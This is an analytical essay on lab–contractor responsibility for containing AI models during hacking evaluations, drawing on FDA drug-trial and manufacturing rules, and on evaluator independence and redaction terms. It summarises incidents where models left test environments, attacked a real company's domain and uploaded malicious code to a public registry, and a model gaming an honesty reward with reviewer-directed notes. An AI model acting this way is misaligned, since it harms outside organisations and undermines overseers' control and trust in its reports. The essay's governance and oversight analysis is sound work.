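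Containment has a rough parallel in drug trials, where sponsors may ship an experimental drug only to participating investigators, and investigators may not supply it to anyone unauthorized. In an AI evaluation, the firm that builds the network is best placed to close the routes out of it. A lab using the US drug rule could transfer that duty if the contract specified which connections must be closed and who tests them. A phrase such as "operates the test environment" might not be enough, and the lab would keep any duty it didn't cover. Under the other rules, the lab would be accountable for an escape however well the contract was worded, so it would want its own evidence that the routes were closed. In any case, the lab should keep the decision to switch off a model's safeguards, since the contractor doesn't control them and may not know what the model can do without them.

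Setting the scope of an evaluation usually involves both the lab and the contractor. The contractor invents the target company and its network, and someone has to tell the model which systems it may attack. In Anthropic's incidents, no prompt did this. Under the US drug rule, a contract that assigned "scenario design" to the contractor would arguably leave the wording of the prompt with the lab. It would be safer for the contract to list two duties, drawing up the list of permitted systems and giving the model that list. Under Article 71 or the device rule, the lab would be accountable for both, so it would have good reason to read the contractor's scenario before using it. A lab that had done so might have noticed that a fictional company had a real company's domain.

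The FDA cited both companies over monitoring in the ceftobiprole case, and AI evaluations could easily produce the same overlap. A contractor that hosts the network can see traffic leaving it, while the lab can read the model's reasoning, which may include a statement that a target looks real. Each can miss what the other would notice. If a lab transferred "monitoring" without specifying what it covered, the contractor would be formally responsible for warning signs in transcripts it might never see. The contract should assign monitoring of the network logs and the transcripts separately, and name the person each side must alert. E6(R3) would also require the lab to check that the contractor was doing its monitoring.

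The drug rules fit worst on the duty to stop a run. A sponsor that decides its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must end the trials concerned as soon as possible, and within five working days. Anthropic's failed runs were all over within two days, so that deadline would have come well after the damage was done. A useful deadline for stopping a run would be in minutes, and either company should be able to meet it alone. Section 312.52 would not prevent a lab from keeping its own duty to stop a run while its contractor accepts a parallel one. Whoever supplies the harness should be responsible for providing a working command to end the run. Anthropic supplied the harness in the January incident, and it would have answered for the broken command under any of the four rules, unless a contract had moved that duty to Irregular under the drug rule.

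A contractor needs its own duty to warn its other clients, because a lab doesn't know who else uses the contractor's test environment. In a drug trial, the sponsor can give these warnings because it knows every site. An investigator must immediately report a serious adverse event to the sponsor, whether or not the drug seems to have caused it, and the sponsor then informs the FDA and the other investigators. Anthropic, by contrast, could tell Irregular what it had found, but only Irregular knew which other clients had run the same tests. Even if contractors had this duty, each lab would still be responsible under Article 71 for telling the organizations that its own model had harmed.

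### Who would have answered for the open connection

Neither Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) nor Lahav's explanation in EconoTimes makes clear who had agreed to isolate the tests. If the contracts left isolation out or covered it only vaguely, the US drug rule would have made each lab accountable for its own runs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google would all have had to answer to the regulator for a fault in a single supplier's tests. Irregular, the only company involved in every case, would not have been accountable for containment.

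That result looks perverse, and it is the main weakness of the default. The default makes sure that someone is responsible, but that may not be the company that made the mistake. It is valuable mostly because a lab that knew it would answer for anything left out of the contract would have had a strong reason to ask Irregular, before the first run, whether the test had internet access and who was checking.

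If a clause had specifically transferred responsibility for isolation to Irregular, the drug rule would have made Irregular answer directly to the regulator. The labs might also have had to answer for failing to notice over several months that Irregular's controls weren't working, much as Johnson & Johnson did over its sites. If the contract had transferred all obligations in general terms, Irregular would have been responsible even for the contents of Anthropic's prompts and a command in Anthropic's harness. An AI version of the rule should not allow such general transfers.

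Under the device rule, Article 71 or E6(R3), each lab would have had ultimate responsibility for the connection, even if its contract expressly required Irregular to close it. The lab could have made a claim against Irregular under the contract, but it would still have had to answer to the regulator itself. Anthropic's promise to make repairs as if it alone were responsible is close to this approach, although the company made the promise voluntarily and after the fact.

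### Would contractors become careless?

One objection to leaving responsibility with the lab is that the contractor then has less to lose from an accident and may take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard. The objection is especially strong here because the contractor can often prevent the accident most easily. Irregular could have closed the connection for all its clients, whereas each lab would have had to discover the fault separately.

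But a client that is responsible can still sue its contractor, refuse to pay or take its business elsewhere. Irregular's clients included four of the world's most important AI companies, so it had strong commercial reasons to keep them happy, yet the connection stayed open for months. Nobody was looking for the fault, so fear of losing business could do little to get it fixed. A harsher penalty for Irregular would have helped only if it had prompted someone to check.

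Drug trials offer some indirect evidence that contractors don't necessarily neglect their work when the client is the one who would be penalized. Getz cites Tufts studies in which heavy use of CROs was associated with faster trials of comparable quality, measured by errors in case report forms and by the number of Forms 483 issued to trial sites. The data mostly come from years when the FDA had never cited a CRO over delegated duties, so contractors seem to have kept up their standards without much threat from the regulator. However, this is a correlation, and sponsors may have given CROs the easier trials. Average error rates also reveal little about rare failures, such as an escape from a test environment.

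The FDA worried more about the opposite problem, sponsors that transfer responsibilities to CROs and then forget about them. Getz reports that the agency voiced this concern at a conference in about 2010. An AI lab would be tempted to do the same, and the consequences could be worse, because the lab controls much of what makes a test dangerous, including which safeguards are removed and often the deadline. Chris Canal's account of a client that dismissed his safety concern suggests that a contractor may also find it hard to refuse a lab's requests. If the contractor took on all the responsibility, the lab would have less reason than the contractor to reduce the risk, despite having more control over it.

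The US drug rule seems to avoid both dangers, since the FDA pursued Johnson & Johnson and ICON over the same trials. The best approach for an AI lab is probably to combine the drug rule's specific written list of duties, and its default for any duty not listed, with the EU principle that the client remains responsible for what it delegates. The contractor should also answer separately for the duties it has accepted.

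A lab can adopt the first two parts on its own. In drug trials, the third depends on an agency that can act against the CRO directly. A warning letter to ICON, for example, became public and frightened the whole CRO industry. No US agency has that role for AI evaluations. If an evaluation contractor fails in a duty it has accepted, its client may be the only party able to enforce that duty, and only as far as their agreement allows.

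## Writing the agreement between lab and contractor

If a lab stays responsible for a test while a contractor does much of the work, the two companies need a written record of who does each part. Drug manufacturers use a quality agreement, which assigns each task that affects quality to the client, the contractor or both. It is separate from the contract that sets prices and delivery dates. An AI lab could copy most of the quality agreement, but it would also need to add a duty from drug trials, where the sponsor must tell the people handling a new drug what it knows about the dangers.

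### Origins in drug manufacturing

The main US text on these agreements is FDA's *Contract Manufacturing Arrangements for Drugs* (2016), guidance for companies that hire others to make, package or test their drugs. It defines a quality agreement as a comprehensive written agreement on how each party will comply with current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the legal requirements for making drugs.

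The guidance is not binding and covers only drugs for sale, not research or the manufacture of drugs for trials. The FDA adds, however, that quality agreements can be extremely valuable there too and that many of the same principles could apply. The guidance counts testing as part of manufacturing, so it also covers laboratories that receive a client's product and report on its properties, much as an evaluation contractor does with a model.

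Section 211.22, *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (eCFR), is one of two older regulations that give the guidance its legal basis. It requires a drug maker to have a unit with the authority to approve or reject its products, including those another company makes for it under contract. The drug maker must put the unit's responsibilities and procedures in writing and follow them.

*Contract facilities* (eCFR, section 200.10) treats a contractor's premises as an extension of the client's own. By accepting the work, the contractor authorizes the FDA to tell the client about inspection findings that affect the client's product. The contractor also can't withhold the results of studies validating its test methods from the client by claiming they are trade secrets. AI labs would benefit from a similar term. A contractor may reasonably regard the design of its test environment as proprietary,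 but the lab still needs to see the evidence that the environment is sealed.

A quality agreement transfers only work, whereas the US rule for drug trials lets a sponsor transfer its obligations to a contractor. The FDA states that neither party can use a quality agreement to delegate its legal responsibilities. Such an agreement therefore suits a lab that accepts ultimate responsibility for its tests but can't perform every check itself.

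### What the agreement covers

Most quality agreements begin with their purpose and a set of definitions. An agreement for an AI test would need to define its terms carefully. For example, "no internet access" could mean that the model can't reach anything outside the test environment, or that it can't browse the web but can still download software from a public registry. A lab and a contractor could both agree to that phrase while expecting different network restrictions.

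The main part of the agreement lists each task, in a chart or in prose, and states whether the client, the contractor or both will do it. The FDA also wants the agreement to identify each site where the work happens, who will check that the equipment is fit for use, and who will approve that check. Separating the check from its approval is useful because the person who approves it has to look at the result.

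Change control is the procedure for altering anything the parties have already agreed on. The agreement has to say which changes need the client's approval beforehand and which the contractor can make without notifying the client. The FDA's list of changes to consider includes new suppliers, new test procedures, and new products on a shared production line. In an AI evaluation, both sides should have to approve a new network route or a rewritten prompt. They should also have to approve a switch to a newer version of the model, since the precautions may have been chosen for a less capable one. The contractor could replace a broken machine with an identical one without asking.

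Contractors also hire subcontractors, and the sponsor's duty of oversight extends to their work under ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice*, E6(R3). Under Section 3.6, the sponsor and provider should document their agreement before the work starts and update it when the transferred activities change significantly. If an evaluation contractor rented machines from a cloud company, the lab's agreement with the contractor would have to cover who checks the cloud company's network settings.

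The agreement sets out how the contractor will report deviations from the agreed procedure to the client, and how the parties will investigate and resolve them. ICH asks service providers in trials to report incidents that might affect participants' safety or the results. The equivalent for AI evaluations would also have to cover effects on outsiders, and it should count any contact with an unlisted system as a deviation, even if the model did no damage. The contractor would then have to report a model that only looked at a real company's website, before another run went further.

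The parties also agree on who keeps the original records and how to make them available to inspectors. The client gets the right to audit the contractor, both routinely and for cause (in response to a particular problem). Because contractors often serve several clients, the FDA wants the agreement to settle what the contractor will tell each client about objectionable conditions found in an audit or inspection, a term Irregular's clients would have needed.

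Prices, delivery terms, confidentiality and limits on liability belong in the commercial contract. The FDA recommends putting the quality terms in a separate document, or at least one that the parties can detach from that contract, and wants staff from both parties' quality units to help draft it. FDA inspectors may ask to see it. A lab could likewise show such a document to an independent assessor without revealing what it pays the contractor.

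Quality and commercial terms can't be fully separated in AI testing, because a tight delivery date like Irregular's affects safety. The quality agreement should therefore list the checks that the parties will not skip to meet a deadline, and the commercial contract should not penalize the contractor for delays those checks cause.

### Agreements that did not excuse the client

Vilvet Pharmaceutical, which sold products made by a contract manufacturer, received an FDA warning letter even though the two companies had a quality agreement. The letter, *Vilvet Pharmaceutical* (2019), describes an agreement that contradicted itself. One part made both companies responsible for complying with section 211.22, and another left the approval or rejection of all products to the supplier. Vilvet was not doing a final review of each batch. The FDA told Vilvet that it was ultimately responsible for approving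 or rejecting its products and for the quality of its drugs, "regardless of agreements in place with your contract facilities."

The agreement also required the supplier to notify Vilvet of changes to its process and send the batch records. But Vilvet lacked adequate procedures for handling them, and when inspectors came, no person or department was doing the quality unit's job. Customers who called the complaints number on the label reached voicemail. A clause requiring a contractor to report accomplishes little if nobody at the client is responsible for reading the reports.

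US regulators chose to be strict about final approval. According to a trade summary of the case, *Warning Letter*, EU manufacturing rules would have allowed Vilvet to assign that approval to an outside partner. The US approach seems better for an AI lab. The lab decides which safeguards to remove from the model, so it should also decide whether the test environment is safe enough for the model without them.

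A company needs to check its contractor as well as the contractor's paperwork. The FDA inspected AACE Pharmaceuticals, a New Jersey company, after finding violations at its contract manufacturer, Brassica Pharma (*AACE Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, 2025). AACE said that it would compare the contractor's certificate of analysis, which reports a product's test results, with the approved specification. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the FDA replied that this did not relieve the company of its responsibility to evaluate, audit and monitor its contractors. An AI lab would be making a similar mistake if it accepted a contractor's assurance that the contractor's network was sealed.

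Following an agreement doesn't excuse a contractor's violations either. The FDA gives the hypothetical example of a contractor that notices powder separating during manufacture. The contractor tries adjusting the equipment, concludes that the process needs a redesign, and asks the client for approval, as the agreement requires. The client refuses, and the contractor continues with the flawed process. The contractor is then violating CGMP, even though it reported the problem and followed the agreement.

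Change control protects a client from unwelcome surprises by requiring its approval for changes, but as this case shows, it also lets the client block a repair. The drug contractor has a legal reason to stop work. An evaluation contractor generally has no equivalent law to cite when a lab wants to proceed with an unsafe test, so the agreement should give it the right to refuse to start a run until a failed safety check is fixed. The agreement should also require the lab to record its reasons for rejecting a proposed fix.

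### Telling the contractor about the model

A contractor can't choose sensible precautions without knowing what it is handling. Drug sponsors convey this information in the investigator's brochure, a summary of what they know about an experimental drug. Under section 312.55 of the drug regulations in eCFR, the sponsor must give the brochure to every participating investigator before the trial begins. It has to contain:

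- a brief description of the drug and its formulation
- its pharmacological and toxic effects in animals and, as far as the sponsor knows, in humans
- how the body absorbs and processes it
- what earlier clinical studies found about its safety and effectiveness
- the risks and side effects to expect, with any precautions or special monitoring they call for

Before taking part, each investigator confirms in a signed statement that he or she has read and understands the brochure. The investigator then can't easily plead ignorance of a risk the brochure included. If the sponsor left a risk out, it can't later claim that the investigator should have known about it. When the FDA was writing its rules on clinical holds, it proposed that a "misleading, erroneous, or materially incomplete" brochure could be grounds for a hold.

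During the trial, the sponsor must continue to inform investigators of new observations about the drug, especially on adverse effects and safe use. It can do so by revising the brochure, sending letters or passing on published studies.

The investigator's brochure goes to investigators because they give the drug to patients. For CROs, ICH says more generally that the sponsor should provide the protocol where necessary and any other documents they need for their work. The sponsor should also communicate the risks it has identified to those who must act on them. An evaluation contractor needs the equivalent of the brochure because it often does a CRO's work and also provides the environment where the model operates.

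The information existed in the Irregular case, at least in general form. A month after its first account of the incidents, Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which traced them partly to its models' recklessness and their habit of explaining away evidence that a system was real. Anthropic wrote that it had described both faults in previous system cards, the reports a lab publishes about a model's abilities, tests and risks.

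Anyone at Irregular could have read those cards. But a system card normally comes out with the finished model, so a contractor testing an unreleased model has only the cards for earlier models. The cards are also written for a general audience, so a contractor would have to work out which findings matter for the design of its network. In its July and August posts, Anthropic does not mention having pointed out either fault to Irregular.

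A direct warning might not have prevented the break-ins, since neither company knew the connection was open. But it would have undermined the assumption that a model would recognize a real company and leave it alone, which made checking for an open connection seem less urgent. If a contractor knows that a model tends to explain away evidence that a company is real, it has more reason to test the network before the first run instead of relying on the model's judgment.

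A brochure for a model could follow the drug version fairly closely. It would identify the exact version of the model, the tools it can use and the safeguards the lab has removed. It would also report the results of earlier tests, including near misses, and describe the situations in which the model tends to misbehave. Anthropic's August post describes a problem that only a lab can know about. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. A contractor that relied on a model's own comments to judge its runs would want to know this.

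The lab would also have to update the brochure. If Anthropic had read the January transcript soon after the run, it could have warned Irregular that a model with a broken target might look for a way onto the internet. The contractor should also tell the lab what it learns, since it may be the first to see a model do something new. The FDA similarly wants manufacturing contractors to share what they learn about a product's quality.

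A lab might leave its most embarrassing findings out of the brochure, particularly those about a model it hasn't announced. Confidentiality terms in the commercial contract can address the fear of leaks, but they do not stop a lab from understating a risk, and no agency can halt an AI evaluation because the lab's warning was incomplete. Even if the lab reports its findings honestly, the brochure covers only the behavior that the lab has looked for. Preparing it should still take little extra work, because the lab has to collect most of the information for its own use.

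Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow practices covering isolation, preparation, scope and monitoring, but the published list includes no commitment by Anthropic to brief them on what it knows about the model.

### A responsibility table for one hacking test

Irregular has promised to work out documentation with its customers that would cover each test's setup, parameters and assumptions. Recording the assumptions is the most valuable part, since the lab and contractor may have had different beliefs about the same network. But describing a test doesn't settle who must confirm that the description is accurate.

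Anthropic's new practices leave a similar gap. They require someone to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, and they require every prompt to set out the scope, but Anthropic doesn't specify which company is responsible for either task. A list that doesn't name the company responsible for each item could leave the same misunderstanding in place.

Suppose a lab hires a contractor to test whether an unreleased model could help a malicious employee steal company data. The contractor has invented the company and hosts its network, while the lab supplies the model, the harness and the prompt. Before the first run, the lab and contractor could fill in a table like this one, with a named person and a deputy for each entry. The last column shows what filling in each row would have revealed at Irregular.

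| Task | What the lab does | What the contractor does | What the row would have exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound network access | Decides whether the test needs the internet, and approves the evidence before the first run | Configures the network to match, tests it from the machines the model will use, and sends the lab the results | Anthropic believed there was no internet access, but the machines had a live connection |
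| Fictional names | Reviews the list of names | Checks every company, domain and software package name when writing the scenario and again before each run | A fictional company's name matched a real domain |
| Prompt wording | Writes the prompt, including permitted targets and actions | Supplies the list of permitted systems and confirms that the prompt fits the network | The prompt denied that there was internet access and set no limits on where to look |
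| Stopping a run | Supplies a tested stop command and ends any run whose target has failed | Cuts the connection without asking if necessary, and reports any target that goes offline | The stop command failed in January, and a later run continued after its target had switched off |
| Custody of logs | Keeps the transcripts and names their reader | Keeps the network logs and a list of every run, and gives the lab access to both | Neither company reviewed the records closely enough to notice the break-ins |
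| Reuse for another lab | Agrees in advance that the contractor may warn other clients about faults | Tells each client that others use the scenario, and warns all of them about a fault the same day | Several labs used a scenario with the same flaw, and only Irregular knew which ones |

The network row must include test results as well as a decision. If the companies had failed to discuss internet access, as the source who spoke to Axios implied, writing down the decision would have revealed the disagreement. But if both wanted a sealed network and someone at Irregular misconfigured it, both would have written "no internet" and signed, and only a test from inside the environment would have shown that the network had internet access.

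The contractor has to check a test scenario for names that somebody already owns and for names that a model could claim. A search for existing domains would have caught the company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked, but not the problem in the Mythos 5 run. According to Anthropic, that scenario included a document telling a fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. The name was free, so the model could register it on the public registry and upload malicious code. To prevent this, the contractor could register such names itself before the test.

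The lab needs the contractor's list of permitted systems to write the prompt, and the contractor needs to see the final wording. At Irregular, someone who compared the prompt with the network diagram could have noticed that the model had a starting point but no boundary. Anthropic now wants boundaries written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that there is no access. If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, such a claim becomes false and may lead the model to think that everything it reaches is simulated, but an instruction still applies.

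The row on stopping should include the maximum length of a run. If Anthropic and Irregular had each written down how long they expected a run to last, they could have seen that the automatic shutdown might remove the research model's target before the model finished. The contractor can cut the connection without asking because a false alarm wastes only some computing time and perhaps part of a result, which is minor compared with an attack on a real company.

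Keeping a list of every run might have revealed the January break-in sooner, because Anthropic could have compared its transcripts with the list and noticed in July that its search had missed a batch of runs. The companies should also agree in advance on who may see the records after an accident. Irregular itself recommends that labs and contractors set up a framework in advance for sharing transcripts. In drug trials, ICH has the sponsor get its service providers to agree to give auditors and inspectors direct access to source records.

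Labs may resist the last row because they don't want competitors to know what they are testing, but the warning doesn't have to reveal that. A contractor can tell its other clients that a scenario has an open connection and a name that matches a real domain, without identifying the lab or model that discovered it. Agreeing to this beforehand also saves time. Irregular informed OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, which is quick for a company still investigating, but long enough for another lab to complete a set of tests on the same network.

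The reuse row could also keep one lab's tests from distorting another's results. The FDA wants quality agreements to address cross-contamination when a contractor handles several clients' drugs. In a shared test environment, one lab's model could leave behind passwords or user accounts that the next lab's model finds, making the second model look more capable than it is.

The table leaves out the contractor's right to publish, which bears on its independence more than on the safety of a run.

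### Keeping the agreement in use

A lab and contractor with three days to finish a test can't negotiate every entry each time. Most entries belong to the scenario and stay the same from one model to the next, so the companies can agree on them when the contractor first builds the scenario. Before each new set of runs, they would recheck what may have changed, such as the network connections, the fictional names and the model version. Software can do much of this checking, but the named people must then review the results and approve them.

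The larger risk is that nobody consults the document again. In PharmaSource's *FDA scrutiny is exposing a CDMO quality oversight crisis*, an article on contract drug developers and manufacturers, an industry expert complains that companies leave quality agreements sitting in a repository and that most are too vague to enforce. This is one person's opinion, but FDA warning letters contain examples of the same neglect. According to *Contract Manufacturing as a Topic in a new Warning Letter*, the agency criticized Sircle Laboratories, which used contract manufacturers, for failing to follow commitments in its own quality agreements.

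A lab can guard against this by building the agreement's requirements into the software that launches the tests. The software could block a run until a recent network test, a completed name check and approval from both companies are on record. This would not improve the checks, but it would prevent staff from skipping them because they were in a hurry or assumed the other company had already done them.

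## Keeping the evaluator's findings independent

A lab that is responsible for containment needs substantial control over its contractor. It approves the network, the prompt and any later changes. That control also lets it influence the result. Refusing a larger token budget tends to lower the score. Cutting off the internet makes an escape less likely but may make the model look weaker than it would be in an attacker's hands. The lab may have honest reasons for both decisions. But a low score can let it release the model sooner or with fewer safeguards, and a contractor that hopes for more work has little reason to object.

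In drug trials, the contract research organization (CRO) works to the sponsor's instructions, and independence comes from having other bodies judge the trial.

### Who judges a drug trial

Under GCP, a sponsor may set up an independent data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the drug. The committee examines the results at intervals during the trial. If the trial conceals who gets the drug from the sponsor's own team, the committee can still compare the groups. If patients on the drug are dying faster, the committee can recommend changing or stopping the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision, but it would have trouble explaining to a regulator why it had ignored advice to stop.

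The ethics committee can withdraw its approval if a trial causes unexpected serious harm. The FDA can impose a clinical hold, and its reviewers run their own analyses of individual patient data when the sponsor applies to sell the drug. US law also requires sponsors to post summary results of most later-phase trials on a public register, whatever their contracts say about confidentiality. These checks make a bad result hard to hide, even if the CRO doesn't report it.

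The arrangement still has weak points. The sponsor pays the CRO and decides whether to rehire it. Contracts commonly give the sponsor ownership of the data and control over publication, so a CRO that disagrees with the sponsor's interpretation may have no right to publish its own. The sponsor also usually chooses and pays the members of the data monitoring committee, and many ethics committees charge for their reviews. Of these bodies, only the regulator sees the data without the sponsor's agreement.

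AI labs have no regulator that reads their raw results, as drug sponsors do. An independent assessor's contract with a lab therefore has to give the assessor more freedom than a contract research organization normally gets from a drug sponsor.

### Money and personal ties

METR is funded by donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. It also refuses donations that employees of the leading companies make or direct. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026, so its funding is no longer small. But it uses large amounts of free tokens from the companies it assesses, for engineering and research as well as evaluations. A lab that withdrew its tokens would make METR's work harder, even though it pays METR nothing.

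In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic adopts a similar standard, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to judge by that standard. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture is big enough that this would not make it dependent on Anthropic, but Faculty, the specialist AI business within Accenture that leads the partnership, is much smaller and could come to rely on the work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers.

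A ban on payment and equity doesn't address social ties between evaluators and lab staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, partly because of METR's own disclosures. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some lab staff. Gyges argues that many of these ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted METR.

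The point about revocation is the hardest to answer because it would apply to any assessor, however scrupulous. The point about friendship has a narrower remedy, since an assessor can disclose its staff's ties and keep those staff off the relevant assessment.

Labs could weaken the financial tie by paying into a common fund, as an article in Tech Policy Press proposes, so that no lab pays its own assessor directly. The article suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, should start the fund. That would provide money quickly, but the forum's members would need to give up any say over which assessors receive it, because otherwise the labs would still be choosing their assessors as a group.

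### Access, publication and redaction

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

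METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, communications with lawyers and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. A lab that stretches a category therefore risks having its own assessor tell the public that the redaction was unjustified.

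These terms apply to METR. Anthropic also works with Accenture and with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks. In September, Anthropic described the Accenture partnership as a step toward embedding evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, but it was still working out many of the details. Readers therefore can't assume that every "independent evaluation" of an Anthropic model gives the evaluator the freedoms METR has, so each report would have to state its own terms.

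OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. These assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The protocols also address disputes, conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
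|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Limited to a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Publication | METR publishes its own assessments | Each assessor publishes its own findings |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information |
| Veto or delay | No veto | OpenAI can request a delay |
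| Comment on the limits | METR may say whether a redaction is justified | Apollo Research may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but researchers told NPR that the company's program fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz makes the same criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to set up the program.

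A limited scope can be acceptable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of only OpenAI's internal tests for behaviors such as deception, and six weeks may be enough for that. But readers may mistake a narrow review for a general endorsement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) addresses this risk through what Apollo calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly what it could and couldn't examine. Both pilots concern how OpenAI's models tend to behave, not the hacking tests that OpenAI buys from contractors.

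Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. OpenAI's protocols cover employee discussions. Any agreement with an assessor should specify what employees may tell it, so that they know how open they can be without breaching confidentiality.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles for assessors OpenAI published in September include time for the lab to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible when an evaluator finds an open route out of a test environment, since publishing at once could help an attacker. It is much harder to justify when the finding is that a model is more dangerous than the lab believed, especially if the lab releases the model in the meantime.

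In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of one section of an Anthropic risk report. The first assessed the section as METR had received it, and the second took account of the changes Anthropic was expected to make. Anthropic could respond, and readers could still see the original criticism.

Little holds labs to any of these terms. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, issued a best-practice document for third-party evaluators in July. Yet Anthropic wrote in its September announcement about Accenture that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

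### What Anthropic's redactions removed

The first large test of such rights came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), over 11 weeks a small team studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models.

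METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in this assessment, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. The work had begun in August, so the older, looser terms may have carried over, and the assessment therefore doesn't show that the October terms have failed. It is an example of what a lab may do with broad redaction rights, even when it trusts the assessor and is willing to see the finding published.

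How much the redactions matter depends on the kind of evidence they removed. If a log shows that a model reached an outside server, an honest assessor can report the fact and readers lose little by not seeing the log. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to put it together. Readers then have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, and other experts can't easily check that judgment. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in her own name, had anticipated this problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outsiders can evaluate them in turn, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators.

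The public still learned something important from METR's access. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was plausibly higher. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Only an outside reader of both versions could have pointed out how much the public wording left out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the lab's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

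METR has criticized Anthropic before. In its May review, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. It objected to the small sample in an employee survey and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". This is good evidence against the idea that METR's social ties keep it quiet. But in both May and November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen to METR's access if it reported, just before a model's launch, that the model was too dangerous to release.

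Redaction terms have varied even within 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted original and judged the redactions, including whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them. The October terms go further by limiting what Anthropic can redact. That is the right default because the lab has to justify each redaction.

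For a hacking test, the two sides could go further and list what the lab may never redact. The list should include the assessor's conclusion, an outline of the harness and budget, the number of runs and refusals, which safeguards were off, and any contact with an outside system. None of this would help a competitor much. The lab could still remove the details of an unpatched vulnerability or a victim's name. If it has to withhold evidence that the conclusion depends on, a second assessor could read the unredacted version and publish whether it agrees. Similarly, the FDA's reviewers can check drug companies' secret data, which competitors never see.

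### Separating containment from findings

Labs can keep control of safety without controlling the results. The lab should control containment, with the contractor doing much of that work, and an independent assessor should control the findings. No firm should do both jobs for the same test.

Labs have not always kept the roles of test builder and independent assessor separate. In July 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), an organization that grades AI companies on safety, that it used independent labs to add a layer of validation for key risks. It named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). A firm may do excellent technical work in both roles, but when it reports on a test it built, it has to decide how prominently to mention its own mistakes. Irregular's account of the 2026 break-ins described a single scenario that did not fit most of Anthropic's incidents.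 An assessor that had not helped build the tests would have had less reason to describe the incidents so narrowly.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outside work that confirms a developer's conclusions from work that supplements the developer's staff with extra expertise or capacity. Building a hacking scenario to order is supplementation, so a lab that presents it as confirmation is claiming a check that hasn't happened.

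Before the first run, the contractor would build the scenario, and the lab would approve the evidence that the network is sealed, following the responsibility table in their agreement. The assessor would review the scenario and decide how to score it, which harness to use and how large a budget the model needs. If the lab refused a setting as unsafe, its decision would stand, but the assessor could publish the refusal and estimate how it affected the score. Any of the three could stop a run. After a run, the contractor would send the transcripts and network logs to the lab and the assessor at the same time, so that the lab couldn't select which ones the assessor sees.

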